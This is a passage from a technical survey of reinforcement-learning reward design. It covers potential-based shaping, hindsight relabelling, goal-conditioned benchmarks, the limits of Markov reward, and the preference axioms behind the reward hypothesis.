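| Improve three days in a row | 8.1 | 18.9 | 8.1 |
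| Alternate for ever | 0 | 21.1 | 0 |

A plain penalty of 4 for slipping back would nearly work, but because of discounting the loop would still have a return of 2.1.

The reason the formula works is that the potentials cancel along the way. Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The remaining term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is 0 if the run has ended, and shrinks towards 0 if the run goes on for ever. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Klassen notes that this holds for all policies, not only optimal ones, so the bonus preserves their order. This result is stronger than the theorem, and it matters for training runs that stop early.

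Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other transformation can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment. Another kind of bonus may still work if the designer knows the environment well, but it lacks the general guarantee. For example, a one-off reward for first entering the Hall may be too small to change which policy is best.

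The ideal potential of a state is its optimal value. If the courier's Φ is 0.9 at the Dock and 1 in the Hall, both steps of the direct walk to the Office earn exactly 0, while staying at the Dock earns −0.09 and walking back from the Hall earns −0.19. Every mistake now earns an immediate negative reward, so the robot no longer has to look ahead. Knowing these values requires solving the problem first, so designers have to use estimates. In one of Ng, Harada and Russell's experiments, an agent crossed a grid on which each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the approximate number of moves left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They report that such potentials substantially reduced learning time.

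Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. A potential is therefore in effect a first guess at the values, which is why it can't change the goal and why a poor one may slow learning.

The theorem covers bonuses added to the original reward, not rewards that replace it. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested such replacements on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box to a target position. Instead of rewarding success, they used several simple functions of the object's distance from the target. The arm learned none of the three tasks with any of these functions. One likely reason is that these rewards penalise clumsy attempts, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box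 at all. Rewards that work for such tasks tend to be elaborate. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite one for stacking two bricks that has five terms, each needing careful weighting.

### One policy for many goals

Another way to deal with sparse rewards is to keep them unchanged and learn more from each failure. An agent that misses its target still reaches some other state, and it has seen one way to get there.

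To use this information, the agent needs a policy that takes the goal as an input. The courier would choose an action based on both its current room and the room it should reach. Leslie Kaelbling studied this kind of learning in 1993. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single function V(s, g) to estimate the value of state s for goal g, including goals absent from training.

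Andrychowicz and colleagues treat each goal as a condition that a state either meets or doesn't, much like a goal in PDDL. Their method, hindsight experience replay, works as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal and let it make an attempt.
2. Store every step of the attempt with the original goal and the rewards for that goal.
3. Choose one or more goals that the agent did reach during the attempt.
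4. Store the same steps again with each of these goals, and recompute the rewards as if the agent had been pursuing it.
5. Train on both kinds of record.

Suppose the courier sets out for the Office, goes right to the Hall, turns back to the Dock and runs out of time. No step succeeds in reaching the Office. Relabelling the attempt with the Hall as its goal makes the first step a success, and the courier learns that moving right from the Dock leads to the Hall. The relabelled record is still accurate, because the goal affects which actions the courier chooses but not their results. The only requirement is that the learning algorithm can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. The Q* update above can, since it needs only the action taken and its result.

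For a step at time t in an attempt that ends at time T, *GCHR* (2025) writes the available goals as

{φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T},

where φ picks out the part of the state that counts as a goal, such as the position of the box. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the method. Success must be a yes-or-no matter, and there must be a known function from each state to the one goal it achieves.

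On the bit problem, a standard learner succeeded with up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it succeeded with up to 50. On the robot arm, the learner solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. It did best when Andrychowicz and colleagues relabelled each step with four or eight states from later in the same attempt. Relabelling helped even when they cared about only one target, and the arm learned faster still when it practised on many. They then moved the lifting policy from the simulator to a real robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in the observed positions, it succeeded in all five.

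### Results in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work uses OGBench, a set of tasks in which the agent learns to reach goals using only a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard protocol, in which the agent attempts each of five pairs of start and goal 50 times at three points late in training. The score is the percentage of successful attempts.

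*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) presents DCRL, the method with the best average score so far on the five hardest long tasks. DCRL averaged 64, while the best earlier method, SHARSA (2025), averaged 55.

| Task | SHARSA (2025) | DCRL (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk a humanoid through a giant maze | 42 | 93 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 90 | 100 |
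| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 55 | 87 |
| Arrange four cubes | 74 | 37 |
| Arrange eight cubes | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 55 | 64 |

*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) explains that the button puzzles are a robotic version of the game Lights Out, in which pressing a button also changes its neighbours.

DCRL exploits a property that goals have when they are states to reach. In Jeon and Lee's set-up, the agent receives 1 on first reaching the goal and the run ends. They discount the arrival step as well, so a goal that takes d steps has a value of γᵈ. For the courier, the Office is worth 0.9 from the Hall and 0.81 from the Dock, and 0.81 is the value of getting from the Dock to the Hall (0.9) times the value of getting from the Hall to the Office (0.9). In general, for any state w on the way from s to g,

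V*(s, g) ≥ V*(s, w) × V*(w, g),

because going through w is one way to reach g, though perhaps not the shortest.

DCRL repeatedly halves a recorded route until it reaches single steps. It learns the values of the shortest pieces first and multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. A route of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds, whereas a method that works back one step at a time needs about a thousand, and each round can add errors. A second part of the training joins pieces of different routes to find shortcuts. When Jeon and Lee trained on long pieces before short ones, success in the maze fell from 93 to 18 per cent.

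The multiplication is exact only if actions have deterministic effects, so the method assumes they do. DCRL does worse on the cube tasks than in the maze, which takes more steps, so the cube tasks are hard for reasons other than length. SHARSA, which does better than DCRL on the cube tasks, is hierarchical, with one policy that picks intermediate targets and another that pursues them. But on CALVIN, where a robot must complete four household-style manipulations in a row, DCRL finished all four in 8 per cent of attempts, and the best hierarchical method did so in 3 per cent.

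### Goals that are not states to reach

Luo and colleagues observe that the same maze can be used for finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. Of these goals, only finding the exit is naturally described as reaching a state. If the run ends with success when the agent first reaches the goal state, the agent cannot pursue a goal of keeping something true, such as staying in the Hall to guard it. A robot that would stay after entering the Hall gets the same return as one that would leave immediately.

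A general reward function can express this goal if the robot receives 1 for every step that ends in the Hall and the run continues after it arrives. Starting from the Dock with γ at 0.9, a robot that enters and stays has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and one that enters once and leaves for good has a return of 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues use similar rewards. Their robot arm loses 1 for every step on which the object is away from the target, and the attempt continues after the object arrives, so the return also depends on keeping it there. The same condition on states can therefore represent a goal of reaching something or of maintaining it, depending on the rule that turns the condition into rewards.

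A reward function can express avoidance as a penalty, whose size determines how far the robot will go to avoid something. Suppose the Hall floor is wet, and the courier can reach the Office in two steps through the Hall or in four steps by a back corridor. It earns 1 for arriving and loses c for stepping into the Hall. The short route has a return of 0.9 − c and the detour has a return of 0.729, so the courier takes the detour if c is more than 0.171. If the back corridor is closed, the courier can only cross the wet floor or never arrive, which has a return of 0, so it crosses if c is less than 0.9. A penalty of 0.5 therefore means "keep off the wet floor if there is another way", and a penalty of 1 means "keep off the wet floor even if you never arrive". The instruction "go to the Office and avoid the wet floor" could mean either, so the designer has to choose between them when setting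 the penalty.

Some avoidance goals can be rewritten as state-reaching goals by adding a flag to the state that switches on if the robot ever touches the wet floor. The goal is then to reach the Office with the flag off. This counts every such arrival as a success and every other outcome as a failure, so it can't represent a preference for arriving after touching the wet floor over not arriving at all. It also requires the task to have an endpoint, which "never step on the wet floor" lacks.

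Relabelling helps little with avoidance goals. If the robot tries to reach the Office and ends at the Dock, the attempt is a useful example of reaching the Dock. But the robot satisfies "not on the wet floor" almost everywhere, so relabelling an attempt with that goal would teach it very little. It has to learn avoidance from the few steps that took it onto the wet floor.

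## Tasks that no step-by-step reward can single out

The designer could find a penalty to fit either meaning of "Go to the Office and avoid the wet floor", but for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the latest step is suitable. Abel and colleagues proved this for sets of acceptable policies and for policy orders, including partial orders that leave some policies uncompared. They also proved it for tasks in which Alice, the designer, gives Bob, the learner, a partial order on trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might put reaching the goal safely within thirty steps at the top, reaching a halfway point within twenty steps next, and everything else below. A reward expresses such a task if the trajectories' returns follow her order.

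### Two rooms and two buttons

The central counterexample has two states, a left room and a right room, and two actions, pressing button A or button B. The agent starts on the left and switches rooms after every press, whichever button it presses. Alice wants it to use a different button in each room, so she accepts the policies AB (A on the left, B on the right) and BA, and rejects AA and BB.

The agent is in the left room on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so a reward earned there on every visit counts with total weight 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²). A reward earned on every visit to the right room has weight γ/(1 − γ²). With γ at 0.9, these weights are about 5.26 and 4.74. Call them w and w′, let l(A) and l(B) be the rewards for the two buttons on the left, and let r(A) and r(B) be those on the right. Then

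V(AB) + V(BA) = w·[l(A) + l(B)] + w′·[r(A) + r(B)] = V(AA) + V(BB).

AB and BA together use every button once in every room, and so do AA and BB, so the two pairs always have the same total return. If AB and BA tie for the highest return, AA and BB must add up to twice that return. Neither can exceed it, so both equal it, and the policies Alice rejects earn as much as the ones she accepts. Letting AB and BA have different returns doesn't help. If each had a higher return than both AA and BB, their total would also be higher, which contradicts the equal totals.

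| Reward (γ = 0.9) | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for A on the left, 1 for B on the right | 10 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 1 for every press | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The same example applies to the other two kinds of task. A set of acceptable policies is a policy order with only two ranks. For trajectories of two steps, the returns of "A then B" and "B then A" add up to the same total as the returns of "A then A" and "B then B", so no reward can give both trajectories in the first pair a higher return than both in the second.

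No reward can single out this task even if the buttons determine where the agent goes next, whatever the discount factor. The totals may then differ, but another argument applies, which Abel and colleagues use in their proofs. Any policy that falls short of the optimum can be improved by changing its action in just one state. One can therefore get from any acceptable policy to an optimal one by changing one state at a time, without the return ever dropping. Every policy along the way does at least as well as the first, so it must be acceptable too. The acceptable policies must therefore form a connected set, meaning that one can get from any of them to any other by changing one state at a time without leaving the set. AB and BA don't form such a set, because getting from one to the other requires passing through AA or BB, which are unacceptable.

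This condition makes other counterexamples easy to find. Abel and colleagues describe a robot that must circle an obstacle in a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The two acceptable policies differ in every square of the circuit. Changing the clockwise policy in a single square makes the robot turn back or get stuck, which Alice doesn't accept. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward can't depend on that.

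The task "always move in the same direction" has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. The difficulty depends on where the robot starts. If it always starts from the same square, a reward of 1 for any first move, and for each later move that continues straight away from that square, makes straight walks the best behavior. This reward can't make the policy choose the same direction in squares the robot never visits. If the robot may start anywhere, every square matters, and no reward can make all four policies optimal without also making some policies that mix directions optimal.

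Unvisited states cause a separate kind of failure. Suppose pressing B in the left room keeps the agent there forever, and Alice accepts only the policy that presses B on the left and A on the right. The agent never sees the right room, so pressing B in both rooms has the same return as Alice's policy under any reward. The courier's 1,024 optimal policies tie for this reason. It seems fair to discount this case because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, the two policies lead to identical courses of events, so a preference about what happens gives no reason to choose between them. The case also disappears if Alice compares returns from every state and not only from the start, but the two-button task remains impossible. In that task, AB and AA produce different events, and a preference between them makes sense, although it conflicts with one of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues place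 on preferences.

### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method for deciding whether a suitable reward exists and finding one if it does. The method works because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. The weights depend on the environment and the policy, but not on the reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats each policy's weights as a point in space. The points for AB, AA, BA and BB are the corners of a parallelogram, with AB and BA at opposite corners. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and the best policies are the points farthest along it. If two opposite corners are tied for farthest, so are the other two, and all four policies are equally good.

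Because returns are weighted sums, Alice's demands become linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. A linear program is the problem of making a weighted sum of unknowns as large or as small as possible while satisfying a set of such inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the weights for each acceptable policy.
2. Compute them for each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues call these policies the fringe.
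3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible, within some fixed range such as −1 to 1.

If the largest ε is above 0, the rewards express the task. Otherwise no reward does. With the two buttons, the fringe consists of AA and BB, and the requirements include

V(AA) + ε ≤ V(AB) and V(BB) + ε ≤ V(BA).

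Adding them gives V(AA) + V(BB) + 2ε ≤ V(AB) + V(BA). The totals are equal, so ε cannot be above 0.

Checking only the fringe saves many comparisons. A courier policy covers nine states with three alternative actions in each, so it has only 27 neighbors among the 262,143 other policies. The same climbing argument shows why the fringe is enough. If an unacceptable policy were the best of all, the climb to it from an acceptable policy would cross the fringe at a return no lower than where it began. The inequalities rule that out, so the best policy is acceptable. Any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it becomes the best one, and this climb must pass through a fringe policy before it enters the acceptable set. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than that fringe policy, and every acceptable policy beats both.

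Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the whole method takes time polynomial in the length of Alice's list. But a complete ranking of the courier's deterministic policies has 262,144 entries, and each added state with four actions makes it four times as long. Writing the list may therefore take more work than running the method.

It also needs rewards that can take any value. Many designers would prefer a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and Abel and colleagues prove that finding such a reward for a policy order is NP-hard. They show that a solver for this problem could also solve a hard problem in logic, deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition names three variables and requires either that at least one of them be true or that at least one be false.

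To translate it, imagine an agent that makes a single choice. Each action leads at random to one of several end states, and each end state has a reward of 0 or 1. A policy is then just an action, and its return is the probability of ending with a 1. Alice's ranking does the rest:

- One action always leads to an end state called Zero and another to one called One. Alice ranks the second action higher, which forces Zero to have reward 0 and One to have reward 1.
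- Every variable has two end states, for "true" and "false", and an action that leads to each half the time. Alice ranks this action strictly between the first two, so exactly one of the pair has reward 1.
- Every condition has an action that leads with equal probability to the "true" states of its three variables. If at least one variable must be true, Alice ranks the action above the one that leads to Zero. If at least one must be false, she ranks it below the one that leads to One.

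A suitable reward exists exactly when some assignment meets all the conditions. The difficulty comes entirely from having to choose 0 or 1. If fractions were allowed, a reward of ½ for both end states of every variable would satisfy the whole ranking, however hard the logic problem.

### How common these tasks are

Abel and colleagues tested whether such tasks are rare by running their method on randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments. Most environments had four states and three actions, with γ at 0.95, and most sets contained two acceptable policies. They varied six parameters, including the number of states, the randomness of the environment and the size of the set, and tested 200 sets for each data point.

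In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were impossible to express. Many sets of acceptable policies that failed the strict standard met the looser one, which requires only that acceptable policies beat all the others. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the sets grew larger and as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues consider the second trend perhaps the most striking, but they warn that the trends may not hold in other environments.

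This last trend is unsurprising, because the set must be connected. Four states and three actions allow 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. Only 324 of these pairs, or 10 per cent, differ in exactly one state, and no reward can single out any of the other pairs. Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks are not confined to contrived cases, which is true of random sets. But a random pair of policies seldom resembles anything a designer would ask for, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a real task would fail.

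A second experiment tested whether a reward computed by this method is useful for learning. It used the small grid with a goal square and a fire, where 35 per cent of moves slipped sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, both choose a move that cannot put the agent in the fire and wait for a slip to carry it onward. One group of learners received the computed reward, and another received the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Each run had 250 attempts of ten steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

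Learners given the computed reward quickly arrived at one of the two acceptable policies, while those given the usual reward settled on policies that were close but didn't match. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the usual reward favors different behavior, which doesn't make it worse. The computed reward also had an advantage, since Alice had to specify complete policies before the method could produce it.

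### One task in several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will face. If she can list the possible environments, she can combine their inequalities in one linear program to look for a reward that works in all of them. Such a reward may not exist, even if the task is expressible in each environment separately.

In Abel and colleagues' example, the agent moves at random from a starting state to room 1 or room 2. In the first environment, action A keeps it in the same room and action B moves it to the other. In the second, the actions have the opposite effects. The task in both environments is to take A in room 1 and B in room 2.

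| Environment | Effect of following the task | Reward that expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| A stays, B switches | The agent ends up in room 1 for good | 1 in room 1, −1 in room 2 |
| A switches, B stays | The agent ends up in room 2 for good | −1 in room 1, 1 in room 2 |

No single reward for being in a room can favor both rooms at once. Abel and colleagues conclude from this that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will be in.

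The example supports a narrower conclusion, partly because it allows rewards only for states. If rewards could also depend on actions, a reward of 1 for taking A in room 1 or B in room 2 would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for such rewards, but they don't give one. The task is also defined by which actions to take, and those actions have opposite results in the two environments. If Alice had wanted the agent to be in room 1, the reward in the first row would have worked in both environments, and only the best actions would have differed between them.

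### Adding memory to the state

All these results assume a fixed definition of the state. In the two-button example, the state includes which room the agent is in but not which button it pressed last, and the task depends on both. A designer who can change the state can add the last button pressed.

If the state includes the last button pressed as well as the room, a reward of 1 for pressing a different button from last time is Markov, because it depends only on the current state and action. With γ at 0.9, AB and BA each earn 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a return of 9, while AA and BB earn nothing. Any optimal behavior from the start is therefore either AB or BA. For the robot circling the obstacle, adding the direction of its last move to the state has the same effect.

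Bowling and colleagues report that Abel, Barreto and colleagues resolved the two-button example in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022) by constructing a new state. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already used this idea in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), where they proposed that a planner attach a formula to each state to track the relevant history. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem then yields an optimal, possibly history-dependent policy for the original one.

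The repair changes what the 2021 theorem means in practice, because a designer who finds no reward for a task may need to add something to the state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests that its algorithms can show when a state representation is insufficient, though they don't identify what is missing. Adding memory doesn't help with the unreached room, because an agent that never enters the room has no experience there to remember.

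Memory also makes the problem larger. In *Reward Machines* (2020), each state of the enlarged problem pairs a state of the environment with a state of the memory, so the two state counts multiply. A single yes-or-no fact doubles the courier's nine states to 18 and raises the number of deterministic policies from 4⁹ to 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion. Value iteration can still handle this, since each sweep takes only about twice as long, but ten such facts multiply the number of states by 1,024.

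At the extreme, the state could contain the entire history. Bowling and colleagues show that if Alice's preferences over histories meet the usual conditions for a numerical utility, she can set each step's reward to the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. That expresses her preferences exactly, but it may require more memory than the agent or the designer has. After 30 button presses there are over a billion possible histories. No state occurs twice in one run, so the agent has little chance to apply what it learned in one situation to another.

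Bob must also be able to see the memory. Suppose Alice keeps track of the last button herself and gives the same rewards, while Bob observes only the room. The four original policies still have returns of 9, 9, 0 and 0, so the rewards rank them correctly, and Bob could find a good one by trying each in turn. But pressing A on the left earns 1 on some visits and 0 on others, depending on what he did on the right. If he tries to learn by estimating the value of each button in each room, the Bellman equation therefore gives no single value for the left room.

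Designers therefore look for the smallest memory that is sufficient. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, which are finite automata, as keeping just enough memory to make a reward Markov again. A fixed finite memory can record whether the agent has pressed A an odd or even number of times, but it cannot check whether the agent has pressed A and B equally often if runs can be arbitrarily long.

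## The preference axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Alice's task with the two buttons is a clear goal, but no Markov reward expresses it. To determine which goals a Markov reward can express, Bowling and colleagues state five axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences, and prove that a Markov reward represents those preferences if and only if all five hold. Their paper now links to a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People still dispute whether goals have to satisfy the axioms.

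### Goals as preferences over histories

Chance may affect which history results, so the preferences are over lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories. A ≽ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

In a given environment, each policy produces a lottery over histories of each length. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good from some length onward. For example, a courier that starts by charging its battery may be behind for twenty steps and ahead from then on, and only the later comparisons count. The same rule can rank policies by their expected total reward at each length. A reward function expresses the goal if this ranking matches the one based on preferences.

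Abel and Ho describe this as one natural way among several to compare policies. It leaves some pairs of policies unranked. For example, if one policy is ahead after every odd step and the other is ahead after every even step, neither counts as better.

Alice's demand about a room the agent never enters, one of the two kinds of counterexample from 2021, violates this assumption before any axiom applies. It ranks one policy above another even though both produce identical lotteries.

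### Four axioms and a reward with memory

The first four axioms come from the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of lotteries:

A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

The courier's owner must compare a delivered parcel and a stranded robot to an undelivered parcel and a charged robot, and either prefer one outcome or call the two equally good.

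Transitivity requires the verdicts to line up:

if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Transitivity requires that an owner who would rather have the parcel in the Office than in the Hall, and in the Hall than at the Dock, also prefer the Office to the Dock. A group that decides by majority vote can violate this axiom even if each member satisfies it.

Independence concerns the effect of adding the same alternative to both sides. For any p strictly between 0 and 1,

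A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Suppose the owner prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and then learns that a power cut may stop the robot before it starts. The power cut is equally likely and equally bad whichever delivery the owner chooses, so under the independence axiom it should not change the preference. Some goals that involve risk or constraints violate this axiom.

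Continuity requires a break-even point:

if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p.

With the courier's usual reward and γ at 0.9, delivery on the fourth step is worth 0.729, delivery on the tenth is worth 0.387, and no delivery is worth 0. So a 53 per cent chance of delivery on the fourth step, with no delivery otherwise, is as good as certain delivery on the tenth. If an owner would not accept any chance of injuring someone, however small, in return for a faster delivery, then no probability of injury makes the faster delivery exactly as good as the slower one, and the owner's preferences violate the axiom.

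Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over histories such that preferred lotteries have higher expected utility. One such function assigns 1 to the best history and 0 to the worst. It assigns any other history its break-even probability, which is the chance of getting the best history rather than the worst that makes the gamble exactly as good as that history. The preferences determine u except for the choice of zero and unit.

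Once there is a utility for whole histories, there is also a reward. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, let

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by t. Over a run, everything cancels except the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. The sum of the rewards therefore ranks runs exactly as the utility does.

For example, if each change of button adds 1 to Alice's utility, the formula gives a reward of 1 for each change. That reward depends on more than the latest step.

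If rewards may depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis therefore holds for every goal that satisfies the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from axioms that keep completeness and transitivity but let the past affect how a person values the future. It then uses the result to look for a smaller state that can replace the full history.

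### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward needs one more condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It limits how an earlier step can affect preferences about what follows. The condition compares the strength of two preferences, although the preferences themselves only rank lotteries.

Lotteries make it possible to compare differences in utility. If A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranging gives u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so a fair coin toss between A and D is exactly as good as one between B and C. Lotteries with uneven odds can express that one difference is some multiple of another.

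Let t·A be the lottery A with the step t placed in front of every history. The axiom requires each step t to have a discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all lotteries A and B

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

In terms of utility, this is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference between them but must not reverse it, and it must shrink all such differences by the same factor.

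Suppose t is a step that the courier wastes at the Dock, and γ(t) is 0.9. Let A be a prompt delivery and B no delivery at all. The odds are then 10 to 9, and under the axiom a 10-in-19 chance of delivery one step late is as good as a 9-in-19 chance of prompt delivery. If γ(t) is 1, the odds are even, so someone who faces a fair coin toss between two histories doesn't mind which of them the step delays, even if one is far better than the other.

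It takes only a few lines to get from here to a Markov reward. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let the reward r(t) be the utility of the step t by itself. If B is the empty history and A is any history h, the equation above becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this again to h, and then to what remains, gives

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

In this return, each reward depends only on its own step. The past affects later rewards only by scaling them all by the same factor, so it can't change which future is best. Conversely, any return of this form satisfies all five axioms.

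The two-button task violates the fifth axiom. After A on the left, Alice prefers B on the right, so the axiom requires her to prefer B on the right when nothing comes before it. After B on the left, she prefers A on the right, so the axiom also requires the opposite preference, and no choice of discounts allows both.

A familiar pattern in human choices has the same problem. Many people prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days. Delaying both options by 100 days reverses their preference.

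When all five axioms hold, Bowling and colleagues can also construct the reward by asking for comparisons. They find the utility of doing a step once and of doing it twice in a row, and compute

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

If taking a step once is worth 1 and taking it twice is worth 1.9, the discount is 0.9. The formula divides by zero if the step is worth nothing, as is true of nearly every step of the courier's delivery. In that case, one can put the step before a history that has value, and the discount is the fraction of that value that remains.

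### Earlier work on discounting and memory

The discount in this theorem may vary from step to step because a fixed one is too restrictive. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives the example of a walker who walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

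Suppose that from the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and taking one more step first is worth 70. From the high path, going down as fast as possible is worth 70, and taking one more step first is worth 60. The first step of delay lowers the value by 10 on either path. With a fixed γ, each further step lowers it by γ times as much as the one before, so never jumping lowers it by 10/(1 − γ) in total. With γ at 0.9, that reduction is 100, so staying on the middle path is worth −20 and staying on the high path is worth −30, the values Pitis reports. For every γ below 1, staying on the high path is worth less than staying on the middle one, although the walker prefers the high path.

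A variable discount removes the conflict. If a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, the resulting utilities match all those above.

Pitis derives this form of discounting from seven axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three are, roughly, that actions the agent can't take don't matter, that a preference between two plans stays the same once the agent has taken the action leading to them, and that the distant future eventually makes little difference. The preferences rank prospects, each a state paired with a policy to follow from it. Pitis avoids ranking records of what happened, because a record doesn't show how the agent would have behaved in a dangerous region that it risked entering but didn't enter.

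Pitis's discount can exceed 1 on some steps, provided that rewards are discounted in the long run. Earlier economists ruled this out because repeating such a step forever would make the utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that some steps can't be repeated forever, and that we shouldn't expect a chess program to have preferences about endlessly repeating the same pawn move.

Pitis assumes that preferences about the future don't depend on the past, and shows how to redefine the states so that this holds. The designer groups together all histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about what comes next, then treats each group as one state. This always works in principle, but even a small environment may need infinitely many groups.

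Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ, exactly one reward function has optimal values that match the true utilities. A designer who wants only the best policy can therefore keep using an ordinary reward function. That function may still rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, as with the middle and high paths, which matters when training stops early.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached a similar result with a single extra axiom, which they call memorylessness. If τ is any course of events that ends in a given state, and L and M are lotteries over what happens from there, then

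τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.

This yields two numbers per step, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows, rather than a plain sum of rewards. Because of the multiplier, a step with a higher reward followed by a better continuation can be worth less overall. Suppose running to the Hall earns 2 but multiplies all later value by 0.1, while walking earns 1 and leaves later value unchanged. If the best continuation from the Hall is worth 10 and the next best 5, running followed by the best continuation gives 2 + 1 = 3, while walking followed by the second-best gives 1 + 5 = 6.

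To rule this out, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, which fixes every multiplier at 1. A still stronger axiom makes utility depend only on the start and end states, as in chess or a swimming race but not in gymnastics. Utility is then a difference of potentials, φ(end) − φ(start). A planner's goal of reaching certain target states is the special case in which φ is 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere.

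Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom includes memorylessness and additivity as special cases. Fixing the discount γ(t) at 1 gives additivity, and removing its upper limit gives memorylessness. They also allow a discount of 0, which marks the end of an episode, and they drop the requirement that the environment be Markov.

### Values that cannot be compared

Critics attack the completeness axiom most. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that expressing a goal as a Markov reward requires the goal to satisfy all five axioms, which rules out goals that involve incomparable values. Happiness and justice may be incomparable if they have no common measure, and so may walking on the beach and eating breakfast. The paper asks researchers to consider other ways to express goals alongside reward.

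It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that one thing can be greater than another only in some respect. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball in length or in mass, but there is no answer to whether it is simply greater. This objection is weaker against a reward for a particular task, because the task may determine which respect matters. For example, a designer who needs something to reach a high shelf can rank the stick above the ball. The objection is stronger against the claim that reward can capture all goals and purposes, because some of them involve several respects at once.

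Bowling and colleagues accept that having no preference differs from being indifferent, and give justice and mercy as an example. One way to tell the two apart is to improve one option slightly. Someone indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with a small coin. A judge with no preference between a just sentence and a merciful one may still have none after a small improvement to either. Assigning each option a single utility can't represent the judge's case, because if two options have equal utility, any improvement to one puts it ahead.

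Robert Aumann objected to completeness in 1962 because it requires too much of the person who holds the preferences. The billion or so histories of thirty button presses already form more than 500 million billion pairs to compare, before any lotteries are included. Bowling and colleagues' version requires still more, since it defines goals independently of the environment and so also requires preferences over histories that cannot occur in the agent's environment. A simple rule can settle all these comparisons, but the rule then creates most of the preferences, and a designer who adopts it for convenience may disagree with some of them.

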